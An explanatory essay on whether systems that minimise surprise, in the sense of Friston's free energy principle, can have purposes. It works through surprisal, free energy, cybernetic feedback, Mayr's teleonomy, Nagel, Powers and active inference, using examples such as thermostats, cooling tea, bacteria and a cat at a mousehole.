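# Can a system that only minimises surprise have purposes?

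## What surprise, goals and purposes are

In the sense that concerns philosophers of mind and biology, a system has a purpose when it has an end of its own and its behaviour succeeds or fails by that end. A person looking for lost keys has a purpose, but a falling stone does not. Many systems fall between these two, in that they keep themselves, or something near them, within a narrow range of conditions. Since the mid-2000s, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed a mathematical language in which all such systems "minimise surprise", which means they keep their sensory states close to those that a model of them treats as probable.

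A thermostat fits this description, and so does a dog following a scent. The thermostat holds a room near the temperature it "expects". The dog turns back when the scent fades, so it keeps smelling what it "expects" to smell. Yet many people would readily say that the dog wants something and hesitate to say so of the thermostat. Philosophers and biologists have looked for purpose in the correction of errors, in planning, in a history of natural selection, in self-maintenance, and in the usefulness of describing a system as if it had aims.

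### Five cases

A cup of tea left on a table cools to room temperature however hot it starts, though no part of the cup steers it there. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on when the room falls below it. A bacterium swims towards food it cannot locate from a distance by sensing whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling, and changing direction more often when it falls. A dog following a trail can lose the scent, search for it and pick it up again further on.

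The remaining case is an imaginary agent that could sit for ever in a dark room, where almost nothing unpredictable would reach its senses. Critics of Friston's approach ask why an agent that only minimised surprise would ever leave.

### Surprisal and the generative model

Surprise here means surprisal. The surprisal of an observation o is −ln p(o), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to o, measured in nats. In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) warn readers not to confuse surprisal with the psychological phenomenon of surprise.

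Suppose a model of a heated room gives a probability of 0.9 to a thermometer reading close to 20 degrees and 0.01 to a reading close to 5 degrees. The first reading has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and the second has 4.6. An observation with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero. The surprisals of independent observations add, so two readings close to 20 degrees have a total surprisal of 0.21 nats. The long-run average surprisal is the entropy of the readings, which measures how unpredictable they are.

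Surprisal always depends on a model. A model of an unheated hut in winter might give the 5-degree reading a probability of 0.9, and the reading's surprisal would then be 0.105 nats instead of 4.6. A claim that an observation is surprising is therefore incomplete without a specified model.

The relevant model is a generative model, a probability model of how hidden states of the world, together with the system's own actions, produce its observations. In the simplest notation, it is a joint probability p(o, s) of observations o and hidden states s. A dog's generative model, if it has one, would relate the position of the trail (hidden) to the strength of the scent (observed). *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) interprets an organism's whole phenotype, including its body and habits, as a generative model of its surroundings.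 That model gives high probability to the observations the organism makes in its usual states. A mammal's phenotype, for example, gives high probability to a roughly constant body temperature, whether or not the animal thinks about temperature.

### Variational free energy

To work out the surprisal of an observation exactly, a system would have to add up the probability of that observation across every possible hidden state. For anything as complicated as an animal's surroundings the sum is out of reach. The usual remedy comes from statistics. The system holds an approximate estimate of the hidden states, q(s), and works with a quantity that is easier to handle, variational free energy:

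F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the second is the surprisal. The divergence measures how far the estimate q(s) is from the exact answer p(s | o), the probability of each hidden state given the observation. It is the average of log[q(s) / p(s | o)], weighted by q(s). Inverting the ratio reverses the sign of this average. The average logarithm of the inverted ratio is at most the logarithm of its average, which is at most log 1 = 0, so the divergence is never negative. Free energy is therefore never smaller than surprisal, and the two are equal when the estimate is exactly right.

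In an invented example, an animal's model contains two hidden states, being in the shade (probability 0.9) and being in the sun (0.1). The model gives hot skin a probability of 0.1 in the shade and 0.8 in the sun. The overall probability of hot skin is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and its surprisal is 1.77 nats. If the animal's skin grows hot but its estimate stays at 0.9 for shade and 0.1 for sun, its free energy is 2.09 nats, which is 0.32 above the surprisal. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities given hot skin are 0.53 for shade and 0.47 for sun. When the animal's estimate shifts to these values, its free energy falls to 1.77 nats, equal to the surprisal.

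The animal can't lower free energy any further by revising its estimate, so it has to move. If it walks into the shade and its skin cools, the new observation has a probability of 0.83, and free energy falls to 0.19 nats once the estimate is updated. On this account, perception closes the gap between free energy and surprisal, while action changes the surprisal.

The formula above contains the exact answer p(s | o), which the system does not have. Whyte and colleagues therefore rewrite free energy as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the estimate has moved from the model's probabilities before the observation, and accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the estimate. A system can compute both from its own estimate and its own model, which is the main reason to minimise the bound instead of surprisal. However, McGregor and colleagues point out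 that free energy in its general form also involves a sum over all possible states of the world, and is manageable to compute only when the system represents those states simply enough.

### The free energy principle in outline

According to Friston's free energy principle, any system that persists apart from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. To survive, a living thing must spend most of its time in a limited set of states, because most of the states its matter could take would kill it. A model fitted to the living thing will give those states high probability, and so low surprisal on average. A system that stays in them therefore looks as if it is keeping surprisal low.

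Even people who use the free energy principle disagree about how much anyone can learn about the world from it. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) describes it as almost tautological and likens it to Hamilton's principle of least action. A physicist can use least action to simulate the path of a particular ball, but it does not teach anyone to throw one. On this comparison, the free energy principle is a general description of "things" defined in a certain way. No experiment could refute its mathematics, though one could show that some real class of objects does not meet the definition.

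Friston's original argument assumed that a system's behaviour over a long time has the same statistics as its typical behaviour at any moment. McGregor and colleagues doubt that organisms meet this assumption. It may hold roughly for core body temperature, but a person is unlikely to have exactly the same waking sensory state twice. They add that a system can stay thermodynamically ordered without making its sensory inputs more predictable.

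Active inference is the theory of perception and action built on the free energy principle. It holds that systems act to make their predictions come true. In the simplest case, a reflex, Whyte and colleagues treat the set point as a prior belief, and the system acts until its observations match what it "believes". Treated the same way, a thermostat set to 20 degrees would "believe" that the room is at 20 degrees. For planned action, the theory adds another quantity, expected free energy, which scores courses of action by their future outcomes.

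The word "expect" can mean to predict, as when a parent expects rain, or to demand, as when a parent expects good manners. McGregor and colleagues propose the term "expectance" to cover both. Their example is an arm that stays still when it should have moved left. If the agent had only predicted the movement, one would look for a change in the prediction, but if it had intended the movement, one would look for more force from the muscles. In the equations, both changes reduce the same discrepancy. A thermostat can therefore "expect" 20 degrees in the mathematical sense, while whether it aims at 20 degrees remains an open question.

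### Three readings of "the system minimises surprise"

Saying that a system minimises surprise may mean only that an observer can describe it that way. This reading is closest to the comparison with least action, and it is very easy to satisfy. For example, an observer can choose a model that gives high probability to tea at room temperature, then describe a cooling cup of tea as a system whose surprisal falls.

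A claim about a system's mechanism is stronger than a claim about how an observer can describe it. It is true only if something inside the system encodes a generative model and an estimate of hidden states, and physical processes adjust the estimate or the system's actions so that free energy goes down. An engineer or a physiologist could look inside the system and find that no such process exists, even where the observer's description fits perfectly.

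A claim about a system's function is different from a claim about its mechanism. Some defenders of Friston's approach describe minimising surprise as the brain's main job. A brain can do a job badly, and showing that it has one takes more than listing what the brain does. A programmer may write code that minimises free energy purely as a classroom demonstration, and the function of that code is to teach. A device may also have the function of keeping a room predictable without computing any probabilities.

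McGregor and colleagues built a simulation that shows how little we can learn about a mechanism from behaviour alone. Their agent moves around a ring of 16 cells. A chemical is most concentrated in one cell and weakens with distance from it. The agent has a sensor that reads only "high" or "low" and a motor that attempts one step clockwise or anticlockwise, succeeding three times in four. The agent's target is one cell on the ring, but another cell on the opposite side of the source has the same concentration, because the chemical spreads evenly in both directions. An agent that reacted only to its current reading could not distinguish the two cells, so this agent keeps a running estimate of its position.

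The researchers then had the agent use 20, 50 or 100 rounds of adjustment to minimise free energy between moves, and averaged 300 runs of 500 time steps for each setting. More rounds brought the agent's estimate closer to the exact Bayesian answer, but agents using fewer rounds spent their time in much the same places. An observer who watched only the movements would have had difficulty telling how much inference the agent was doing. McGregor and colleagues also stress that the equations of such a simulation describe two coupled physical systems and contain nothing specific to agents, so the beliefs and desires are part of an interpretation that the theorist adds.

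### Goals, functions and purposes

Goal-directed behaviour reaches or keeps an end state by compensating for disturbances. In the 1970s, the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two marks of such behaviour, plasticity and persistence (Okasha 2022, *Goal Attributions in Biology*). Plasticity means the system can reach the end state by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means it adjusts internally to stay on course when disturbed. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood near 90 per cent whether a person drinks a great deal or sweats heavily.

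A function is what a part or process is for, as distinct from everything else it does. Many things with functions have no goals. As Okasha notes, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers are structures, and only activities and processes can be directed at an end.

Even where a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they move to keep the light around them constant, which makes constant light the goal. Wright took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that an animal can steer by one thing and benefit from another that merely accompanies it. He is less persuaded that the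 two differ when reaching the goal causes the benefit. If constant light caused the benefit, keeping the light constant would itself have helped the plankton survive, so a biologist could count that as the function too.

Having a purpose also requires that the end belong to the system itself and that its behaviour succeed or fail by that end. The biologist Francisco Ayala, as summarised in the encyclopedia INTERS, separates external or artificial teleology from internal or natural teleology. A household that sets its thermostat to 20 degrees gives the device an external end. If a fault holds the room at 30, the thermostat fails by the household's standard, but philosophers dispute whether it also fails by any standard of its own. A system can have an end of its own as well as one given to it. A police handler may want the dog to follow a trail in order to find a missing child, while the dog,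 which knows nothing about the child, may have some end of its own in following it.

Ayala further divides natural teleology into two kinds. In the first, a process reaches one fixed end state despite changes in its surroundings, as when an egg develops into a chicken. In the second, a process has no predetermined end state, as when organisms adapt over evolutionary time.

### Teleology, teleonomy and Mayr's programs

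Teleology is the description or explanation of things by their ends. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote in *The Idea of Teleology* that it was the prevailing view of the world before Darwin. It came to embarrass biologists, largely because it seemed to require future events to cause present ones. If a turtle comes ashore in order to lay eggs, it has not yet laid them when it sets out, so the laying cannot cause the journey. Many biologists therefore said only that the turtle came ashore and laid its eggs.

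The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this scruple unnecessary, and in 1958 he suggested the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, to make plain that recognising end-directedness "does not carry a commitment to Aristotelian teleology" as a causal principle. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, thinks that Pittendrigh misread Aristotle, who distinguished ends from the causes that set things in motion. But he thinks Pittendrigh drew a valuable distinction between describing a process as directed at an end and explaining why it is. A biologist who separates the two can reject a bad explanation of end-directedness without denying that the process is end-directed. Hennig also found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used the word in 1937, when he wrote of describing people "teleonomically", by what they seem to be trying to do, without supposing that some inner trait drives them to do it.

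Mayr redefined the word. He called a process teleonomic when it is directed by a program, by which he meant coded or prearranged information that guides the process to its end. The program exists before the process starts, so no future state has to cause earlier events. A bacterium moving towards oxygen and a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched are both teleonomic. Mayr contrasted these with "teleomatic" processes, which reach an end state only because of external forces and physical laws. The cooling tea is an example of a teleomatic process.

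Mayr's full scheme had five categories: teleomatic processes, teleonomic processes, adapted features such as antlers, purposive behaviour that rests on planning, and cosmic teleology, the supposed drive of nature towards perfection. In an interview for Web of Stories, he illustrated purposive behaviour with a pride of lions that splits into two groups to surround its prey. He said that science could explain the first four categories and that the fifth did not exist.

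Mayr's distinction between programmed and merely law-governed processes has drawn several objections. Nagel replied that the knee reflex is programmed yet seems to have no goal, and that a rule strict enough to exclude automatic processes would also exclude clocks, which Mayr wanted to keep. Hennig argues that bone growth counts as both internally programmed and externally directed, because the genetic code lies inside the organism but outside the process of growth. He also objects that Mayr built an explanation into a word that Pittendrigh had meant for description. If "teleonomic" means "directed by a program", nobody can discover that a teleonomic process has no program. Okasha adds that geneticists now regard the genome as highly responsive to its surroundings, and much less as a fixed store of instructions that starts a process and directs it to completion.

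## The cybernetic view that purpose is the correction of error

Some thirty years before Mayr traced end-directed behaviour to a program, the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, traced it to a loop that corrects error. A system senses how far it is from some state, acts to narrow the gap, and senses again. They thought it made no difference whether the system was an animal or a machine. Mayr knew this view and rejected it. According to Okasha, he accepted that negative feedback often helps a process reach its end despite disturbances, but thought that it only made the process more precise and that what mattered was the mechanism that starts the process.

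### Four divisions of behaviour

The idea came out of a failed wartime project. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between a current state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to turn the idea into a general classification.

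Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. They ignore the object's internal structure to describe animals and machines in the same terms. They then divide behaviour four times.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour as active or passive by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy, even if it stored that energy earlier. It is passive when all the energy comes directly from outside, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside, as with a bird soaring on the wind.

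In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random if not. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" in time or space with some other object or event. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague enough to make the definition "operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because they regard the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact. For example, someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses to bring it to the mouth but does not choose which muscles contract in which order.

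Rosenblueth and colleagues further divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast for nerve impulses from its eyes to change the strike, so its behaviour is purposeful but lacks feedback. When there is feedback, the remaining error controls what the object does next, and they call only this behaviour teleological. The distinction is less clear than it seems, because they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since some signal from the goal must direct the movement at some time. The snake receives its signal before it strikes.

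Rosenblueth and colleagues' last division is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba following the source that attracts it is non-predictive, and they put a bloodhound following a trail in the same class. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They thought that a rat or a dog probably could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

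### The clock, the gun and the torpedo

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that only some machines have purposes. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have none. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards a final condition. A person can use a gun for a definite purpose but can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. By contrast, they call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. If the target ship turns, the torpedo turns after it, because the ship's position relative to the torpedo controls the steering.

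This let them keep the word "teleology" without letting the future cause the past. The torpedo's present error, not its later collision with the ship, steers it. They thought biologists had been right to reject causes that come after their effects, but wrong to reject the concept of purpose as well. Teleological systems in their sense can be fully deterministic.

### A controller that settles and one that runs away

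A controller with a single variable is enough to show how feedback works and how it fails. Let x be the temperature of a room and r the set point. The gain, k, is the share of the current error that the controller tries to remove at each step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(r − x(t))

Each step multiplies the error, r − x(t), by 1 − k. Suppose the set point is 20 degrees and the room starts at 16. With a gain of 0.5, the error runs 4, 2, 1 and the room warms from 16 to 18 to 19. With a gain of 2.5, the error runs 4, −6, 9. The controller pushes in the right direction every time, but so hard that the room ends up further away on the other side. The error shrinks only if k lies between 0 and 2. (A household thermostat is cruder than this, since it only switches the heating on or off.)

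Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots in this way, swinging more and more widely until it misses. They compare it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They found the likeness so strong that they proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

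The runaway machine is a problem for their own definition, however. They restrict "teleological" to behaviour under negative feedback, and they say that feedback with too little damping turns positive at some frequencies. By that definition the machine stops being teleological just as it starts to fail, yet it can only fail if it still has the goal. They identify the machine's goal by saying that someone designed it to hit the light, and the patient's goal by saying that someone asked for the glass to be carried. Both descriptions rely on a purpose from outside the feedback loop.

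Someone who knows the form of the controller can find its set point without asking the designer. From the temperatures 16, 26 and 11, they can work out that the set point r is 20 and k is 2.5. The set point is a fact about the mechanism even though the temperature keeps moving further from it. But the same three temperatures would also fit a device built to get away from 20 degrees by ever larger jumps, and the equation is consistent with both descriptions.

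The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine in the late 1940s that could recover from this kind of instability. His homeostat had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the currents in the others. If a magnet swung past a set limit, a switch in its unit stepped to a new electrical setting, one of 25 that Ashby had chosen at random. The switches kept stepping until the four units reached a combination, out of 390,625, that kept every magnet near its centre. Ashby called this property ultrastability.

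The room's equivalent would be a second loop that replaces the gain whenever the error exceeds, say, 10 degrees. With a gain of 2.5, the fourth error is −13.5, so the second loop draws a new gain. If it draws 0.5, the next two errors are −6.75 and about −3.4, and the room settles. A system can therefore correct its errors without an engineer finding the right gain for it. Ashby still chose the limits the magnets had to stay within. Once they were inside those limits, the homeostat did nothing more until something disturbed it.

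### Why the controller already minimises surprise

Suppose now that the controller "expects" its set point, in the sense that its model gives the temperature a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean r and standard deviation σ. The surprisal of a temperature x is then

−ln p(x) = (x − r)² / (2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π))

The second term is the same for every temperature, so surprisal rises and falls with the square of the error. Because temperature is continuous, p is a probability density, and differences between surprisals matter more than their absolute values. With σ at 1 degree, surprisal is lowest at exactly 20 degrees, where it is 0.92 nats.

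| Step | Temperature with k = 0.5 | Surprisal (nats) | Temperature with k = 2.5 | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8.92 | 16 | 8.92 |
| 1 | 18 | 2.92 | 26 | 18.92 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.42 | 11 | 41.42 |

The slope of the surprisal at any temperature is (x − r)/σ². A system that always moves downhill, by a fixed multiple η of the slope, therefore follows the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + (η/σ²)(r − x(t))

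This is the controller's equation, with k equal to η/σ². Correcting the error is the same process as descending the surprisal curve. The runaway controller also moves in the downhill direction, but its steps are so long that it lands higher up on the other side of the curve. The controller in this example senses the temperature directly, so it has no hidden state to estimate wrongly, and its variational free energy equals its surprisal.

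If correcting error is enough for purpose, a system that only minimises surprise can have a purpose, and a well-tuned heating controller is an example. Describing this controller in terms of surprisal adds very little. The only new quantity is σ, which cannot be inferred from the controller's behaviour, because a σ of 1 with an η of 0.5 produces exactly the same temperatures as a σ of 2 with an η of 2.

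The cup of tea also follows this equation. By Newton's law of cooling, the tea loses a fixed share of the temperature difference between it and the room in each interval, so r is the temperature of the room and k is a small positive number. A record of temperatures approaching 20 degrees would not distinguish the tea from the controller, but opening a window would. If the air around the tea falls to 10 degrees, the tea cools to 10 too. If the open window takes 1 degree from the heated room at every step, a controller with a gain of 0.5 holds the room at 18, slightly below its set point but far from the temperature outside. The controller keeps its r when the surroundings change, unlike the tea, whose r is the temperature of its surroundings.

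### Taylor's criticism and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the classification in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science, the journal that had published it. The same issue carried a reply from two of the classification's authors and a rejoinder from Taylor.

Some of the criticism concerned definitions. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then a perfectly static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also noticed that the definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which Rosenblueth and colleagues use once and never define. In ordinary usage, the word means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship, which makes the definition far too broad. A firework's flight would count as purposeful, because the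 firework supplies its own energy, which makes the flight active, and comes to rest in a definite spatial relationship to a roof.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarked that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their paper. In a passage that opens the book chapter *The Engineering of Purpose*, they describe a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver. They also denied that a machine's designer determines its goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their example of a weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent victims, against its designer's intentions.

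The car example is a good answer to the view that a machine's pursuit must differ in kind from a person's. It does not help with the firework or the static object, which are problems because the definitions are too wide. The narrower class of feedback behaviour excludes both, since neither changes what it does according to how far it is from some end. But if purpose requires feedback, the snake's strike should no longer count as purposeful. The car example also raises its own difficulty, because a driver who meant only to frighten the man and brake at the last moment would drive the same way until then.

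### Persistence, plasticity and the ball in a bowl

Later philosophers and biologists tried to describe more exactly the pattern of behaviour that a goal-directed system shows. Tugby groups Sommerhoff (1950), Braithwaite (1953) and Nagel (1961) together as "system-property" theorists. For them, whether a system is goal-directed depends on its current organisation, not on its history or its designer's intentions, so a system that came together by accident could be goal-directed.

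Nagel's two marks, plasticity and persistence, come from this tradition. Braithwaite concentrated on plasticity. Part of Sommerhoff's definition is, roughly, that if the disturbance had been different, the response would have differed in the way needed to produce the same result. The controller with a gain of 0.5 has both marks, because it approaches 20 degrees from either 16 or 24, and does so again after someone opens and closes the window.

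A ball in a bowl also seems to have both marks. It ends up at the bottom from any starting point on the side, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. (In dynamical systems theory, the bottom of the bowl is an attractor.) Yet most people would hesitate to say that the ball has the goal of reaching the bottom.

The 1943 classification first divides behaviour into active and passive, and only active behaviour can be purposeful. The ball's behaviour is passive because its energy comes from whoever lifted it up the side. The same test excludes the cooling tea. But the source of the energy is a poor guide to purpose, because the test also excludes soaring birds, and a vulture that circles on rising air while looking for a carcass surely has a goal.

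Nagel tried to exclude the ball by adding a condition of independence, which he adapted from Sommerhoff and called "orthogonality". Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure, but it is meant to rule out processes that merely follow from simple physical law, such as a marble coming to rest at the bottom of a bowl. The idea is that a disturbance and the response to it must be able to vary separately. Once someone has pushed the ball two centimetres up the side, its weight and the slope fix the force that pulls it back. But a fall in room temperature does not by itself fix what a heater does, because an electrician could turn down the gain, cut a wire, or connect the sensor backwards so that the heating came on when the room was hot.

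A critic could reply that physical law also fixes the heater's response, once the wiring is part of the description, and that a potter could have made a dome instead of a bowl. The best defence of Nagel's condition is that the heater has one part that senses the temperature and another that changes it, and either can break while the other still works. The ball has no such parts. On this reading, the condition excludes the ball and the tea but includes the vulture, so it does better than the energy test.

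McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, prefer to accept that the ball is slightly goal-directed. They hold that a goal-directed thing is a small object inside a much larger structure, a field, that guides it. Because a ship's noise surrounds it, a homing torpedo can start anywhere within the noise and recover its course as long as it stays there. A dung beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, so that other beetles do not steal it, and corrects its course by the Milky Way. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, much as one would expect of a clock from the 1943 paper, but a watch that takes its time from a phone corrects itself.

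Gravity is the field that guides the ball. McShea and Babcock rank the ball far below the beetle because the ball has nothing relevant nested inside it. The beetle contains fields and guided parts at several levels, as well as separate systems for navigating, avoiding obstacles, detecting smells and regulating its body.

Ranking systems by degree avoids drawing a sharp line between the ball and the beetle, but a field does not determine what the goal is. An engineer could wire a second torpedo to steer away from noise, and the sound of the same ship would then guide it just as reliably to open water. A heated room has a temperature at every point, but nothing in the air makes 20 degrees the target. McShea and Babcock accept that internal mechanisms carry out the corrections, but hold that the field provides the direction. In these cases the direction also depends on the mechanism.

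### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1963, the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat seems to have a goal, but its object is missing. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal by a relationship to another object and require signals from that object, but there are no signals from an absent mouse. Braithwaite's account relies on observing how systems of some kind have reached an end, and leaves unclear how to treat behaviour that never reaches it. Field theory cannot appeal to a field from the mouse, although McShea and Babcock suggest that neural fields inside an animal may guide its wants.

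Scheffler saw that simply dropping the requirement of success does not help. If the cat need not catch anything, its crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse, waiting for a bird, and many other goals.

The obvious repair is to define the cat's goal by what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, in the spirit of Sommerhoff's definition. Tugby argues that this attributes both too many goals and too few. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it is not crouching for cream. And if the owner would offer the cat salmon just as a mouse came out, the cat would turn to the salmon and catch no mouse, although it had been waiting for one all along.

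Adding that the cat would catch the mouse if no obstacle intervened requires saying what counts as an obstacle. A complete list would be endless, and defining an obstacle as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse makes the claim trivially true. Tugby does not claim to prove that every such analysis must fail, but he recommends exploring the idea that being goal-directed is a real and irreducible property, possibly a kind of power. This property would explain what the cat would do, rather than consist in it. That would solve the problem of the missing mouse, but it would give up the cybernetic aim of explaining purpose without presupposing any.

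The engineer William Powers offered a different repair within control theory. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argues that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. The standard example in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* is a car's cruise control. It senses only the car's speed, not hills, headwinds or a heavy trailer. To hold the speed at 65 miles an hour, it has to keep changing the fuel supply, so the speed is predictable but the fuel consumption is not.

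Powers thought that a diagram in Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* had misled a generation of life scientists. It showed an arrow marked "input" entering the system from outside. The arrow stood for the reference signal, the value with which the system compares what it senses, but these scientists took it for a stimulus. Engineers draw the reference signal as an input because people need to set their machines. Powers held that in an organism, internal processes set the signal and nobody outside can reach it. He called such a signal a "purpose".

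He illustrated the mistake with experiments in which a person keeps a moving cursor on a mark. The experimenter counts any distance between the cursor and the mark as an error. But the person could decide to hold the cursor a fixed distance to one side, and would then be making no error by their own reference. The experimenter could only stop and persuade the person to aim at the mark. In practice, experimenters tell people to do this beforehand, so the results never show that the person could have chosen another aim.

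On Powers's account, the cat can have a reference signal for having a mouse in its paws whether or not there is a mouse in the hole. The cream shows only that the cat has other references that could take over, and the salmon would change the reference but not what it had been until then. The runaway controller still has 20 degrees as its reference, and the ball has no reference signal at all. Powers's account therefore handles the missing goal object, failure and the ball, while none of the purely behavioural accounts handles all three.

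Powers admits that an observer can find the reference signal only indirectly, from the state to which the organism keeps returning its inputs, and a cat at an empty mousehole returns its inputs to no such state. But the difficulty of discovering a goal does not show that there is none. Okasha makes a similar point against Nagel, who had objected that nobody can observe Mayr's programs. A more serious worry is what makes the cat's reference signal represent a mouse. A thermostat's reference may be just the position of a dial, but the cat's would have to represent something absent, and Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems can literally have inner representations of their goals.

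Powers's emphasis on input also brings the cybernetic view very close to the idea of minimising surprise, since surprisal too is a property of what a system senses. Both views have an odd consequence. A warm lamp beside a thermostat can keep the sensor at 20 degrees while the rest of the room is too cold for the household, yet the error is zero and the surprisal is minimal. Powers would reply that a system's inputs include every consequence of its actions that could matter to the system itself.

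By Powers's standard, too, the thermostat's purpose belongs to the household. If an engineer adds a second controller that lowers the setting when fuel runs short, a process inside the device sets the reference for the room, but the engineer has still set the reference for the fuel. Powers proposed a similar hierarchy within organisms, in which higher control systems set the references of lower ones. The references at the top must then come from some other source.

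## The active inference view that purpose is planning against future surprise

A control system of the kind Powers described acts on an error that it can already sense. A dog that has lost a trail, by contrast, has no scent to follow, and it may have to walk away from where it last smelled its quarry to pick up the trail again. Defenders of active inference think this difference matters for purpose. They accept that one can describe a thermostat, and even a cooling cup of tea, as minimising surprisal, but they argue that neither has a model of its own actions with which to compare the surprises that each action would lead to.

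### Temporal depth

A generative model has temporal depth when it covers the future as well as the present, including the futures that different actions would bring about. A shallow model relates what a system senses now to the hidden states causing it. A deep model also gives probabilities for what the system would sense a minute later if it turned left, and what it would sense if it turned right. These predictions are counterfactual, since the system will take at most one of the turns.

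The cup of tea has no such model, since nothing in the cup represents the temperature it will have in ten minutes. A person who finds the tea too hot may add cold milk because she predicts that the milk will cool it and that drinking it straight away would burn her tongue. She may take a small sip first to find out how hot it is. The tea would have become drinkable without her, but only she compares ways of making it drinkable.

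Evolution by natural selection also lacks temporal depth. Some theorists describe selection as lowering surprisal, because over generations it leaves the variants that suit their conditions. But selection works only on existing variants, and it does not preserve a harmful mutation just because it would be useful in the next ice age. Mayr had likewise denied that historical processes such as evolution act purposefully. The active inference view replaces Mayr's program with a model of the future, and like his account it avoids making later events cause earlier ones.

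Some defenders of the view call the tea's cooling Markovian, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. They call planning non-Markovian, because a planner's behaviour depends on outcomes that have not happened. This doesn't reliably separate the two, because an imagined outcome can affect a dog only through the present state of its brain, so a sufficiently full description of the dog would be Markovian too. The useful difference is that the dog's present state, unlike the tea's, includes a model of what would follow from several actions.

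### Three imaginary creatures

*From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) shows what depth adds by describing three imaginary creatures loosely modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*.

The simplest creature has a fixed expectation that nutrient will surround it. It can run, which means swimming straight on, or tumble, which means turning at random and setting off again. It runs if the gap between the nutrient it expects and the nutrient it detects has shrunk since the last sample, and tumbles if the gap has grown. This tends to carry it towards food. But it cannot follow a trend over many samples, and Corcoran and colleagues describe it as "locked in a perpetual present". A chance dip in the signal may therefore send it tumbling out of a rich stream of nutrient.

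Another creature has an internal clock and a second layer of processing that follows slower changes. It lives in a fluid that thickens as the temperature drops at night, so swimming then takes more energy. At first it treats the extra effort as a sign that it is swimming the wrong way, and tumbles more often. In time it associates the effort with a phase of its clock, and does most of its energy-intensive chemical work by day. It then slows down at its usual hour even if the evening is warm. It acts on a forecast, sometimes against the evidence of its senses, but it cannot work out what would happen if it did something else. A horse's winter coat is a real case of anticipation without choice. The coat starts to grow in response to the changing length of the day, and we need not suppose that the horse decided to prepare for winter.

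The most elaborate creature can simulate the results of its actions before taking them. Suppose strong sunlight dries up patches of nutrient. The creature compares the results of tumbling in a sunny world and in a shady one, and estimates which world is more like its actual surroundings. Where there is a lot of sun, setting off at random is risky, so it stays in the shade and tumbles only when the nutrient has almost run out. It can also act simply to find out which kind of world it is in, which is known as epistemic action.

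Corcoran and colleagues attribute cognition only to the creature that can simulate alternatives. However, they are defining cognition, and purpose might not require that ability. Even the simplest creature reaches nutrient from different starting points and returns to its course after a disturbance, which are Nagel's two marks of goal-directed behaviour.

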